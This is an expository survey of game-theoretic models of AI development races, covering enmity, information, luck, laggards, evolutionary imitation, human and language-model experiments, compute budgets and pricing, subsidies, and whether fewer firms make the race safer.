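Teams in this model cannot leave a disaster completely unpriced, because a winner that causes one forfeits the prize. The closest case is full enmity, where a team gets 0 both when a rival wins safely and when any team, including itself, causes a disaster. The payoffs would be the same if the AI were an ordinary product whose failure hurt only its maker.

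In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out that the model also fits disasters from which society recovers, such as one that leads to a complete ban on the technology. They extend the model to show that a pledge to give away part of the winnings has the same effect on safety as lower enmity.

The payoffs leave out everyone outside the race. A modeller can include the world's losses only by lowering *e*, as in the last row of the table. Even then, some risk remains, although a social planner would accept none. The only drawback of safety in this model is that it lowers a team's score relative to its rivals. It uses no money or computing power. If every team chose total safety, the most capable one would still win and there would be no disasters. Two teams with full enmity, *μ* = 1 and public information would then each expect a payoff of 0.5,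 instead of the 0.17 they get in equilibrium.

Lower enmity in the 2013 model already covers the case where a disaster costs more than winning is worth, which Roussel and colleagues say their moratorium model allows and the 2013 model does not. In the 2013 model's terms, their states have an enmity of *w*/(1 + *C*), where *w* is the winner's advantage and *C* the cost of a disaster, and every boundary between their four "worlds" depends on *C* and *w* only through this ratio. When the states are equally capable and uncertainty is low, both race if the ratio is above about 0.39, and both pause if it is below about 0.10. The stag hunt between those values must come from the moratorium model's other changes, which are to offer only two policies and to let luck affect who wins.

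Another limitation is that the teams choose only once. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, a reader doubted that teams become more dangerous by learning about their own progress, because a lab may become much more careful if its leaders come to believe that their current or near-term work could threaten humanity. Secrecy can also do harm when rivals respond to each other over time. Gan notes that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

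### When luck also decides the winner

A team in the 2013 model wins for certain even if its score is higher by only a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed this rule so that a better score only improves the odds. If *k* is capability minus safety, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

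Here *m* is the **decisiveness** of the race. When *m* is 0, a coin toss decides the winner. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 62 percent chance of winning when *m* is 5, 73 percent when it is 10, and 99 percent when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the rule approaches the one in the 2013 model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety brings a bigger increase in the chance of winning. The atomic bomb project may have become more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, scientists knew much better what building a bomb would take, and the United States greatly increased its spending.

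In this version, ignorance is still at least as safe as private information. But public information is no longer more dangerous than private information in some of the races where it was in the 2013 model. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues with two states, an enmity of 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6.

When luck plays a larger role, weaker states, which tend to be less careful, win more often, and this raises the risk. But skimping on safety also becomes less rewarding, so states take more care. When capabilities are public, closely matched states respond strongly to the lower reward, and a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to take risks. Safety improves more slowly when capabilities are private, because no state can be sure that it is too far behind to win.

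This reversal may be harder to produce than the example suggests. At these settings, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 percent for both private and public information, so public information added almost no risk to begin with. In a race where skill matters more and the initial difference in risk is larger, it might take more luck to reverse the order.

Whether openness would make the race between AI labs safer therefore depends partly on *m*, which Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to quantify. They suggest that competitors who expect fast progress, or who are certain about the main technical questions, probably believe the race is decisive.

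Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness contribute to a disaster. This matters for AI because a lab that comes second may still have built a dangerous system. Each state then has less control over the total risk, and so less reason to be careful. With an enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, a state whose rival contributes equally to safety chooses only 55 percent of the safety level it would choose if only the winner's safety affected the risk. In the example above, without any luck, that would raise the risk from 20 to 56 percent.

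In another extension, the states differ in how much they want to avoid a disaster. Even a state that strongly wants to avoid one takes less care when avoiding it matters less to its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this to happen when a democracy races an autocracy.

Their historical cases show how the effect of information could depend on the size of the gap between rivals. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile arsenal, hoping that the United States would give up, but American leaders believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik publicly revealed a small gap and set off the space race. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. Most countries that knew they were far behind the nuclear powers never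 tried to catch up.

The cases fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. They mostly show whether countries sped up, while the theory is about how much safety they gave up to do so. There are also only four cases, and each has other possible explanations. Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, also received help with peaceful nuclear technology.

### Laggards that gamble

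When capabilities are public in the 2013 model, a large gap between the teams makes the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a large gap can also make the race more dangerous. In its model, two states learn about a technology, advancing by chance through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version it knows how to build. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race, but a state understands its older versions better and can use them more safely. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

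The payoffs are 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster. These are the 2013 payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so enmity means the same thing.

In one example, deploying the most advanced version a state can build carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, and deploying the version one step below carries a 1 percent risk. A state at level 1 with a rival at level 2 can take the 11 percent risk now or wait. It waits if enmity is moderate or if its version has little chance of success. If the trailing state then catches up, the race becomes more dangerous because both states deploy.

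If enmity is high and the weaker version has a good chance of success, the laggard deploys it at once despite the risk. Catching up would make this race safer, because at level 2 the laggard could deploy an equally powerful version with only a 1 percent risk. Stafford and colleagues call such laggards frustrated but capable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who fell behind also chose unsafe development more often.

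The two models give different results for large gaps because the weaker side's chance of winning differs between them. In the 2013 model with public information, the leader always takes just enough risk to stay ahead, so the weaker team never wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state can win from behind with a less advanced version. A leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

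Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk, an effect they call risk compensation. In another of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and using an older version carries a 5 percent risk. If deploying the most advanced version carries a 21 percent risk, then in one equilibrium neither state deploys anything unless the laggard catches up, and then they use the older version. The chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 percent. If engineers cut the 21 percent risk to 16 percent, both states deploy their most advanced versions immediately, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17 percent. Further safety improvements would reduce that chance, but the deployment risk would have to fall far below 16 percent to bring it back to 4 percent. Lowering enmity never increases the danger in this model.

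Stafford and colleagues also solved a version in which a failed deployment mainly harms the state responsible. The leader then has no reason to deploy early to prevent its rival's disaster. But capable laggards still gamble, and safety improvements can still backfire, so neither result depends on the disaster being shared.

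## Races in which only the careless developer pays, and experiments with people and language models

In Han and colleagues' race model, a setback wipes out only the careless team's earnings and does no damage to outsiders. The teams can still end up in a prisoner's dilemma.

Two teams race over *W* steps. In each round, a team either follows safety procedures, which costs it *c* and moves it one step forward, or ignores them, which costs nothing and moves it *s* steps, where *s* > 1. In each round, the teams also divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and teams that finish together split it. A team that has ignored safety in every round suffers a setback with probability *q*.

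In the standard example, the race is 100 steps long, the prize is 10,000, the market is worth 4 a round, safety costs 1 a round and careless teams move at 1.5 times the normal speed. Han and colleagues compare average payoffs per round. Two careful teams each get 50 a round from their half of the prize and 2 from the market, minus 1 for safety. A careless team finishes in 67 rounds, so if it beats a careful rival it gets 150 a round from the prize and 2.4 from the market, both multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback.

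| What the teams do | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Only this team is careless | 122 | 61 | 15 |
| Only the rival is careless | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both are careless | 62 | 31 | 8 |

When *q* is 0.2, each team does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, and both are better off if both are careless than if both are careful. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is 0.6 and a stag hunt when *q* is 0.9.

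### Three zones

Evolutionary game theory models players who copy one another instead of working out their best choice. Each member of a population (100 players in this case) follows one strategy and occasionally compares its payoff with another player's. The further behind it is, the more likely it is to copy the other player's strategy. Now and then, a player tries a strategy at random. A large population tends to adopt whichever strategy earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to be careful or careless.

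Against such an opponent, a careless team wins the whole prize half the time and shares it half the time, which averages three quarters of a prize. A careful team averages one quarter, since it shares the prize with other careful teams and gets none of it from careless ones. Carelessness therefore wins three times as much, and does so *s* times as fast. If the prize is large enough to swamp the market income, safety spreads only when

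*q* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

For the two teams together, the only advantage of carelessness is speed, because they share the same prize either way. They are better off if both are careful when

*q* > 1 − 1/*s*.

With *s* at 1.5, the two cut-offs are 78 and 33 percent. Above 78 percent is what Han and colleagues call the compliance zone, where safety spreads. Between 33 and 78 percent is the dilemma zone, where unsafe play spreads although the teams would do better with safety. Below 33 percent is the innovation zone, where unsafe play spreads and is also better for the teams.

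The dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to about 67 percent, and from there to 78 percent it is a stag hunt in which imitation leads to the worse equilibrium.

More competitors widen the dilemma zone, because a single careless team can take the prize from all the careful ones. With *N* teams, the 3 in the first formula becomes *N*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*). For five teams this is about 11.4, which raises the upper cut-off from 78 to 94 percent.

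Retaliation does not help in a short race. Han and colleagues included a strategy that starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move. Against a careless rival, a team using this strategy falls behind in the first round and never catches up, because both teams then move at the same speed. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, by contrast, a threat to respond in kind could sustain caution.

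### Who gets hurt

At a setback probability of 60 percent, a team that turns careless against a careful rival still gains 10 a round, even with the whole expected loss from its own setback included. Its rival's payoff drops from 51 to 0.6, entirely because the rival loses the race. Making the careless team liable for the damage from a setback would change nothing, since it already bears all of it.

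Two papers give reasons for treating the risk as personal. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, contrast AI with climate change and say that AI risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons, which rarely harm their owners by accident, whereas many of the most severe AI risks may fall first on developers and immediate users. But harm that falls on developers first can still reach others later, and harm to users is also an external cost unless the developer has to compensate them or loses them as customers.

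Han and colleagues found the same cut-offs for a short race when setbacks also hit careful rivals. This is a weak test of a disaster that ruins everyone, because a careful team that has lost the race has only 0.6 a round left to lose, and that version of the model leaves out anything the team might value apart from its earnings in the race, such as its staff's lives.

### When regulation lowers welfare

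Han and colleagues warn that regulation in the wrong zone can do harm. When *q* is 0.2, a rule that forces both teams to be careful cuts each team's payoff from 62 to 51.

That loss depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two careless teams win the same prize as two careful ones but sooner, and averaging per round makes a prize won 1.5 times as fast count as 1.5 times as large. This makes sense if the teams go straight on to another race of the same kind, but less sense for a single contest for supremacy. Over the whole race, two careful teams would get 5,100 each and two careless ones 5,133 each before any setbacks. By that measure, the teams are better off with safety once *q* exceeds about 0.7 percent, and the innovation zone almost disappears.

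The loss also depends on counting only the racers, since social welfare in the model is their average payoff. If each setback also caused bystanders more than about 3,500 in harm, roughly a third of the prize, safety would be better for society even with payoffs measured per round and *q* at 0.2.

For very long races, Han and colleagues recommend the opposite, that policy may need to encourage risk-taking. If the race takes a million steps, the prize adds only 0.01 a round, so market earnings matter far more. They also assume that customers may discover a team's carelessness, in which case the team earns nothing that round. If this happens half the time, careful play spreads whatever the setback probability *q*, although the teams would jointly earn more by being careless whenever *q* is below 33 percent. This calculation, too, omits harm to the customers.

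### Punishments, pledges and networks

A regulator who wants to step in only when there is a dilemma needs to know both the risk and the speed advantage, which are hard to estimate early in a technology's life. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments*, careful teams instead punish careless rivals by slowing them down, which also slows the careful teams. If the punishment stops both teams, neither wins the prize, and safety can then spread throughout the dilemma zone. But punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses risk-taking in the innovation zone. Rewards that speed up careful rivals avoid this problem.

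Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose pledges instead. Before the race, each team can pledge to be careful. The pledge binds only if both teams make it, and only a team that breaks it is punished. A team that refuses can take risks, but rivals who would have pledged then become careless too, so it gains no advantage over them. In the model, this produces more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone and avoids over-regulation in the innovation zone.

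The pledges work well partly because only the two developers are at risk. If a setback could also harm the public, they might both decline to pledge because they both benefited from carelessness, and nobody would represent the people who might get hurt.

In all these versions, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks, where each competes only with its neighbours and copies only them. On a grid where each developer has four neighbours, the results hardly changed. In networks where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, unsafe play became rarer in short races, and the dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear.

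This effect vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours. Hubs therefore seem to be influential because they compete in more races and so earn more, which makes others want to copy them. Making a few hubs permanently careful shifted many of the other developers towards safety. In long races, one such hub among 1,000 developers usually converted the entire population, even when risk-taking would have brought higher payoffs. It is uncertain how much of this applies to advanced AI, where only a handful of companies lead and no large population imitates them.

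### People playing the race

*To regulate or not* used simulated players. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, the first author of the paper on the original model, recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 of them completed the experiment. They paired participants at random and asked them to act as rival companies.

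Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so races averaged nine rounds. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, with the same market payoffs as in the model. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, with a risk proportional to the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

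If players stick to one choice throughout, their expected points are as follows.

| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Only this player always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Only the rival always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

The last two columns look like stag hunts, but players could also mix safe and unsafe choices within a race. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who makes a single unsafe choice in a nine-round race wins the whole prize instead of half. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one choice brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so making it is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing safely. The same temptation makes tied teams undercut each other in *Racing to the Precipice*.

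From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The two researchers had predicted that people would choose the unsafe option less often at 90 percent than at 60, but they did not. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, did not predict their behaviour in it.

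The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it had a different mix of nationalities from the others. Its higher rate of unsafe play is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that adjust for participants' backgrounds and the pairing of players.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival played unsafe as after it played safe. This resembles the tit-for-tat behaviour that people often show in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments.

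The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safety, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimate is reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to play unsafe again. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, and they caution that the results are associations, not proof of cause and effect.

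The participants spent about twenty minutes playing for a few pounds. A company has far more at stake, more time to think, and staff and regulators who may object, so the 56 and 64 percent figures don't indicate how often AI labs cut corners. The experiment gives some reason to expect that people who compete over speed will respond more to what a rival does than to a change in their own risk. It cannot show how people weigh harm to others, because a setback took money only from the player responsible. A test of that would need setbacks that also take money from the rival or a bystander.

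### Language models playing the race

In August 2026, a team that included both researchers reported on seven language models playing the same two-player race, each against copies of itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares 60 records of play from each model with the records of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, 56 percent of people's choices were unsafe, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

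The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices at each level of maximum risk. The figures for people start from the second round, and each figure for a language model comes from only ten races. The first row gives the predictions of an evolutionary model of this experiment, in which players can also copy their rival's last move.

| Player | Risk 10% | Risk 60% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99 | 98 | 2 |
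| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

Neither the people nor these five models showed the sudden switch to safety that the evolutionary model predicts at high risk. Claude Opus 5, which is not in this breakdown, came closer. It played unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This pattern is best for two players who always match each other's choice, because both playing unsafe is slightly better for them than both playing safe at 10 percent risk and far worse at 90 percent.

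GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but the averages don't show that people's play was more varied than the models'. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 record fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Some of this gap is expected, because the human records come from 340 people and each set of model records comes from one system.

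The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. In a separate test, the researchers described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because this rate depends partly on the prompt, it is poor evidence of how a company's managers would behave.

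It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race after a move and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Larger models may do much better, but sensible-looking moves do not prove that a model has kept track of the race.

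The study also included races among three, four and five companies, using two of the language models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. The original race model predicts that carelessness spreads across a wider range of risks when there are more competitors, but neither rate rose steadily with the number of companies. These races don't isolate the effect of competitor numbers, because adding companies also left each with a smaller share of the same market. After paying for safety, three careful companies each earn 0.33 a round, while five each lose 0.2.

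## Firms that divide a budget between speed and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety slows a team down but uses no resources. Real developers need the same chips to train stronger models and to make them safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore give each firm a limited budget, so spending more on speed leaves less for safety.

### Splitting a fixed pool

The three economists conclude that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry moves resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

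A simplified race shows how this can happen. Its equations and numbers are illustrative and do not come from their working paper. Suppose *n* firms divide a pool equally, and each firm's share is its budget. If they spent the whole pool on speed, AGI would arrive in two years on average. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spending on speed. The chance *q* that the winner causes a disaster is half the fraction of its budget that it spends on speed, so a winner that spends 40 percent on speed has a 20 percent chance of causing one. A safe winner gets a prize *V* of 100. If there is a disaster, every firm loses *D*, also 100, whoever causes it. Firms discount the future at 5 percent a year.

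When AGI arrives, each firm can expect

(1 − *q*)*V*/*n* − *qD*.

Let *U* be the value of this today, after discounting for the wait. A firm that spends a little more on speed becomes more likely to reach AGI at any given moment. Getting there is worth *V* − *q*(*V* + *D*) on average. But the firm also becomes less safe, which costs it a further *q*(*V* + *D*), and it gives up *U*, the value of carrying on with the race. It stops adding speed when

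*V* − 2*q*(*V* + *D*) = *U*.

A firm takes more risk when it expects to gain less from the race. An extra rival lowers each firm's chance of winning the prize, which lowers *U* and so raises *q*.

| Firms | Budget spent on speed | Chance of disaster | One firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Chance of disaster if every budget doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 11.6% | 77 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 43% | 21.4% | 18 | 20.8% |
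| 3 | 50% | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 54% | 26.8% | −8 | 27.0% |
| 5 | 56% | 27.8% | −13 | 28.2% |

A single firm hurries only because it would rather have the prize sooner, and it takes almost nine years on average to get it. With five firms, the average is less than four years. Adding a second firm does the most damage, and each later firm adds less.

### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size, above which firms keep racing although achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

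In the illustration, the critical number is three. With five firms, each expects to lose 13 when AGI arrives, or about 11 in today's money. A firm that quit while the other four carried on would expect to lose about 23, because it would still suffer any disaster but could no longer win the prize.

UChicago Harris suggests this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing heavily in it. A firm's participation in the race is therefore poor evidence that its managers expect AGI to turn out well, even for the firm.

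The number of firms at which a race stops being worthwhile for them depends on how much of the disaster's harm they count. In the illustration, this critical number is 2 + *V*/*D*, where *V* is the prize and *D* is the loss a firm counts from a disaster. It is 3 if that loss equals the prize and 12 if the loss is a tenth of the prize. If a firm counts no loss beyond the missed prize, the race never has negative value for it, however many firms take part. The public could therefore lose heavily from a race that every firm still considers worthwhile.

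Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that larger budgets per firm always bring AGI sooner. Larger budgets also lower the risk when there are fewer firms than the same critical number, but raise it when there are more.

The equation for *U* suggests why. Larger budgets shorten the wait, so firms discount the outcome less. If they expect to gain from AGI, the race becomes worth more to them, and they take more care to protect that value. If they expect to lose, an earlier arrival makes their position worse. Slowing down would also delay AGI by less, since their better-funded rivals will reach it soon anyway. In the table, doubling every budget therefore lowers the risk when there are one or two firms, leaves it unchanged with three and raises it with four or five. Except with a single firm, the effect is small compared with the effect of the number of firms.

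### Mergers, budgets and promises

These results complicate the case for limiting computing power. In the two-firm race, halving both budgets would raise the chance of disaster from 21.4 to 22.1 percent and delay AGI from about five years to nine. Someone who thinks governments would use the extra years well might accept the slightly higher risk, but the limit does not make the firms more careful.

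Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then giving the remaining ones enough support to pursue both safety and capability. In the illustration, cutting the number of firms from five to two lowers the risk from 27.8 to 21.4 percent, and doubling the remaining firms' budgets lowers it further, to 20.8 percent. Almost all of the benefit comes from having fewer firms. Giving the support without reducing the number of firms would slightly raise the risk.

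UChicago Harris reports that if one company convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Suppose one of the two firms in the illustration commits to spending 38 percent of its budget on speed instead of 43. Its rival, which now has more to lose from a disaster, cuts its share to 41 percent. The value of the race rises from 14.6 to 15.1 for the firm that made the commitment and to 17.1 for its rival.

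The incentive supports only modest restraint. If the first firm halved its spending on speed, the race would be worth 13.0 to it, less than before, and 26.8 to its rival. The rival must also know about the commitment and believe it before it chooses. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as a static race enriched with market structure. Firms in a static race choose only once, so they cannot wait to see whether a rival keeps its word.

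A rule that binds every firm avoids this problem. If a law held all five firms to spending 30 percent on speed, each would expect to gain 1.5 from the race instead of losing 11. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms that call for industry-wide rules may be acting out of self-interest, because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

The last policy is a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. Cautious public entry can improve welfare in some environments, according to the working paper's abstract, and UChicago Harris says it could also encourage private competitors to be more careful. That effect is not obvious, because the public project would also add a competitor.

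Suppose a public project has the same budget as each of the two private firms and spends 20 percent of it on speed, and the firms get no prize if the project wins. The project wins 18 percent of the time, with a 10 percent chance of disaster when it does, so the overall chance of disaster falls from 21.4 to 20.3 percent. But the private firms become slightly less careful because the project might take the prize from them. In this illustration, a public entrant makes private firms more careful only if they expect to lose more from the race as it stands than from a public victory, which can happen only above the critical number.

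### When cheaper computing power makes AI safer

A government or a chip supplier can also influence the race through the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let firms buy as much of it as they like at a price *r* per unit and divide it between performance and safety. If a firm spends *x* units on performance and *y* on safety, it achieves

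performance *P* = *Bx*ᵝ

safety *S* = *Ay*ᵅ/*P*ᶿ.

*A* and *B* measure how productive the firm is at each task. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more computing power. If either exponent is 0.5, quadrupling the computing power used for that task doubles its output. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because neural network performance tends to follow it, though they had much less evidence that safety does.

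The remaining exponent, θ (theta), measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. When θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. When it is 1, doubling performance halves the safety that a given amount of safety work achieves. θ can be negative if customers will buy only systems that are also safe, and Jensen and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles as an example.

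A firm avoids causing a disaster with probability *S*/(1 + *S*), so a safety level of 4 means an 80 percent chance. Its chance *w* of winning is its share of the total performance. In the main version, any firm can cause the disaster, including a loser. If σ (sigma) is the chance that none of them does, a firm's payoff is

σ*w* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*x* + *y*),

where the prize is 1 and *d* is the firm's own loss in a disaster.

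When the firms are identical, dearer computing power makes the race safer if and only if

θ > α/β.

To see why, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and cheaper chips lead a firm to quadruple both *x* and *y*. Its performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double its safety, but the higher performance divides safety by 2 to the power θ. If θ is 0.5, safety rises by 41 percent. If θ is 1, safety stays the same, and if θ is 1.5, it falls by 29 percent.

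Firms may also change how they divide their computing power. The following figures allow for this and give the chance that at least one of two identical firms causes a disaster when *A* = 10, *B* = 1 and *d* = 1.

| θ | Price of 1 | Price of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 20% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 13% |

Only the change within each row is meaningful, because the level depends on the units in which one measures performance.

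A tax on chips would therefore make the first of these races more dangerous and the last one safer. To choose the right policy, a government would need to know how θ compares with α/β for the systems it is worried about. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which model size had similar effects on training language models to be helpful and training them to be harmless. But that study concerned chatbots that people could easily check, so it provides little evidence about systems that might escape control, which could become much harder to make safe as they grow more capable.

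### Subsidies for one firm

A government could also charge firms different prices for computing power. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to a single firm can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, provided that the firm would lose something in a disaster. Its rivals can then barely compete, so the firm no longer has to concentrate on performance and can spend its cheap computing power on safety.

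A smaller subsidy can have the opposite effect, because it lets the firm race harder without driving its rivals out. Even the large subsidy works only if firms value performance solely as a means of winning. A firm that also wanted powerful AI sooner for other reasons might spend the subsidy on speed.

When one firm is better at producing performance, a subsidy's effect on safety depends on which firm receives it. Jensen and colleagues studied a case in which one firm was twice as productive as its rival and a subsidy halved the price of computing power. If θ is high, subsidizing the leader is safer than subsidizing the laggard, because a larger lead reduces the pressure on the leader to cut corners. At the highest values of θ they examined, subsidizing neither firm was safer still. If θ is low, both firms are willing to invest in safety, but subsidizing the leader may push the laggard to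 cut corners. In that case, subsidizing the laggard is safer if either firm can cause the disaster.

When only the winner can cause a disaster, supporting the firm that worries more about safety helps if its rival believes that safety is trivially easy, but it can backfire if their beliefs are closer. When the firms differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is often safer to subsidize the one with less to lose. With an advantage, that firm feels less pressure to race, and its more cautious rival will not sacrifice much safety to catch up.

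Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly, so they computed equilibria for many sets of parameter values and kept only the claims that held in all of them. There may be exceptions at values they did not test.

### The loss that each model counts

In Jensen and colleagues' model, each firm counts its own loss *d* and the prize it would forfeit in a disaster, but not the harm to outsiders. With θ at 0.5 and a price of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 38 percent when *d* is 0 to 27 percent when *d* is 1 and 22 percent when *d* is 2.

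In both Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model and Jensen and colleagues' model, all firms suffer if any one of them causes a disaster. But Jensen and colleagues do not let firms enter or leave the race, so their model cannot show whether a firm would rather stay out, which is the choice the critical number concerns.

### Whether fewer firms are safer

Polborn, one of the three economists behind the critical number, had reached a different conclusion about large markets a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, each player chooses how few restrictions to put on its technology. A player with looser restrictions is more likely to win, and the least restricted technology determines the chance of a catastrophe. A single developer would be safer than two. As long as no player values the prize more than it fears the catastrophe, two is the most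 dangerous number of competitors, and adding more makes the race safer.

Polborn's formula for the chance of catastrophe with *N* players is

1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)απ)].

Here π is the value of the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly the contest favours the more powerful technology. If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss and doubling a technology's strength multiplies its odds of winning by eight (an α of 3), the formula gives a risk of 6.7 percent for two players and 6.1 percent for three. For ten it gives 2.6 percent, but that figure accounts only for small changes of strategy, and one of the ten could gain by nearly doubling its strength. The safest level at which no player gains by deviating carries a risk of about 3.4 percent, and the risk is still highest with two players.

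The models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether a developer has to win to cause a disaster. In the fixed-pool illustration, a firm's carelessness matters only if it wins. As rivals multiply, it wins less often, so it has less reason to worry about its own mistakes. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player endangers everyone even if it loses. An extra rival makes recklessness less likely to win the race but doesn't make it less dangerous. If a dangerous AI could escape from a lab in third place, the case for consolidation is weaker than the fixed-pool model suggests.

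The case also depends on the pool being fixed, which may be a reasonable assumption when chip production limits the whole industry. If each new firm brings its own computing power, as in Gan's model, entry also adds resources to the race. Blocking a new firm would then keep those resources out, while merging two existing firms would leave the total unchanged.

Even a monopolist may not be careful enough. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares when a single firm would release a risky AI system with when society would want it to. The two agree only if the harm that falls on others, divided by the firm's own liability, equals the benefit to consumers divided by the firm's profit. For example, if consumers gain three times as much as the firm earns, the firm has the right incentive only if it pays for a quarter of the total harm. If it pays for less, it will tend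 to release too early.

Concentration has other downsides that these race models leave out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats the concentration of power in the hands of those who control AI as a separate risk. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging all Western efforts into one would be bad because it would concentrate too much power, though it considers the overall balance very unclear.

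A merger would also leave foreign competitors in the race. Forethought thinks a single Western project could either increase or decrease racing between the United States and China. The project would probably be harder to steal from, but China might put more effort into trying. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead.

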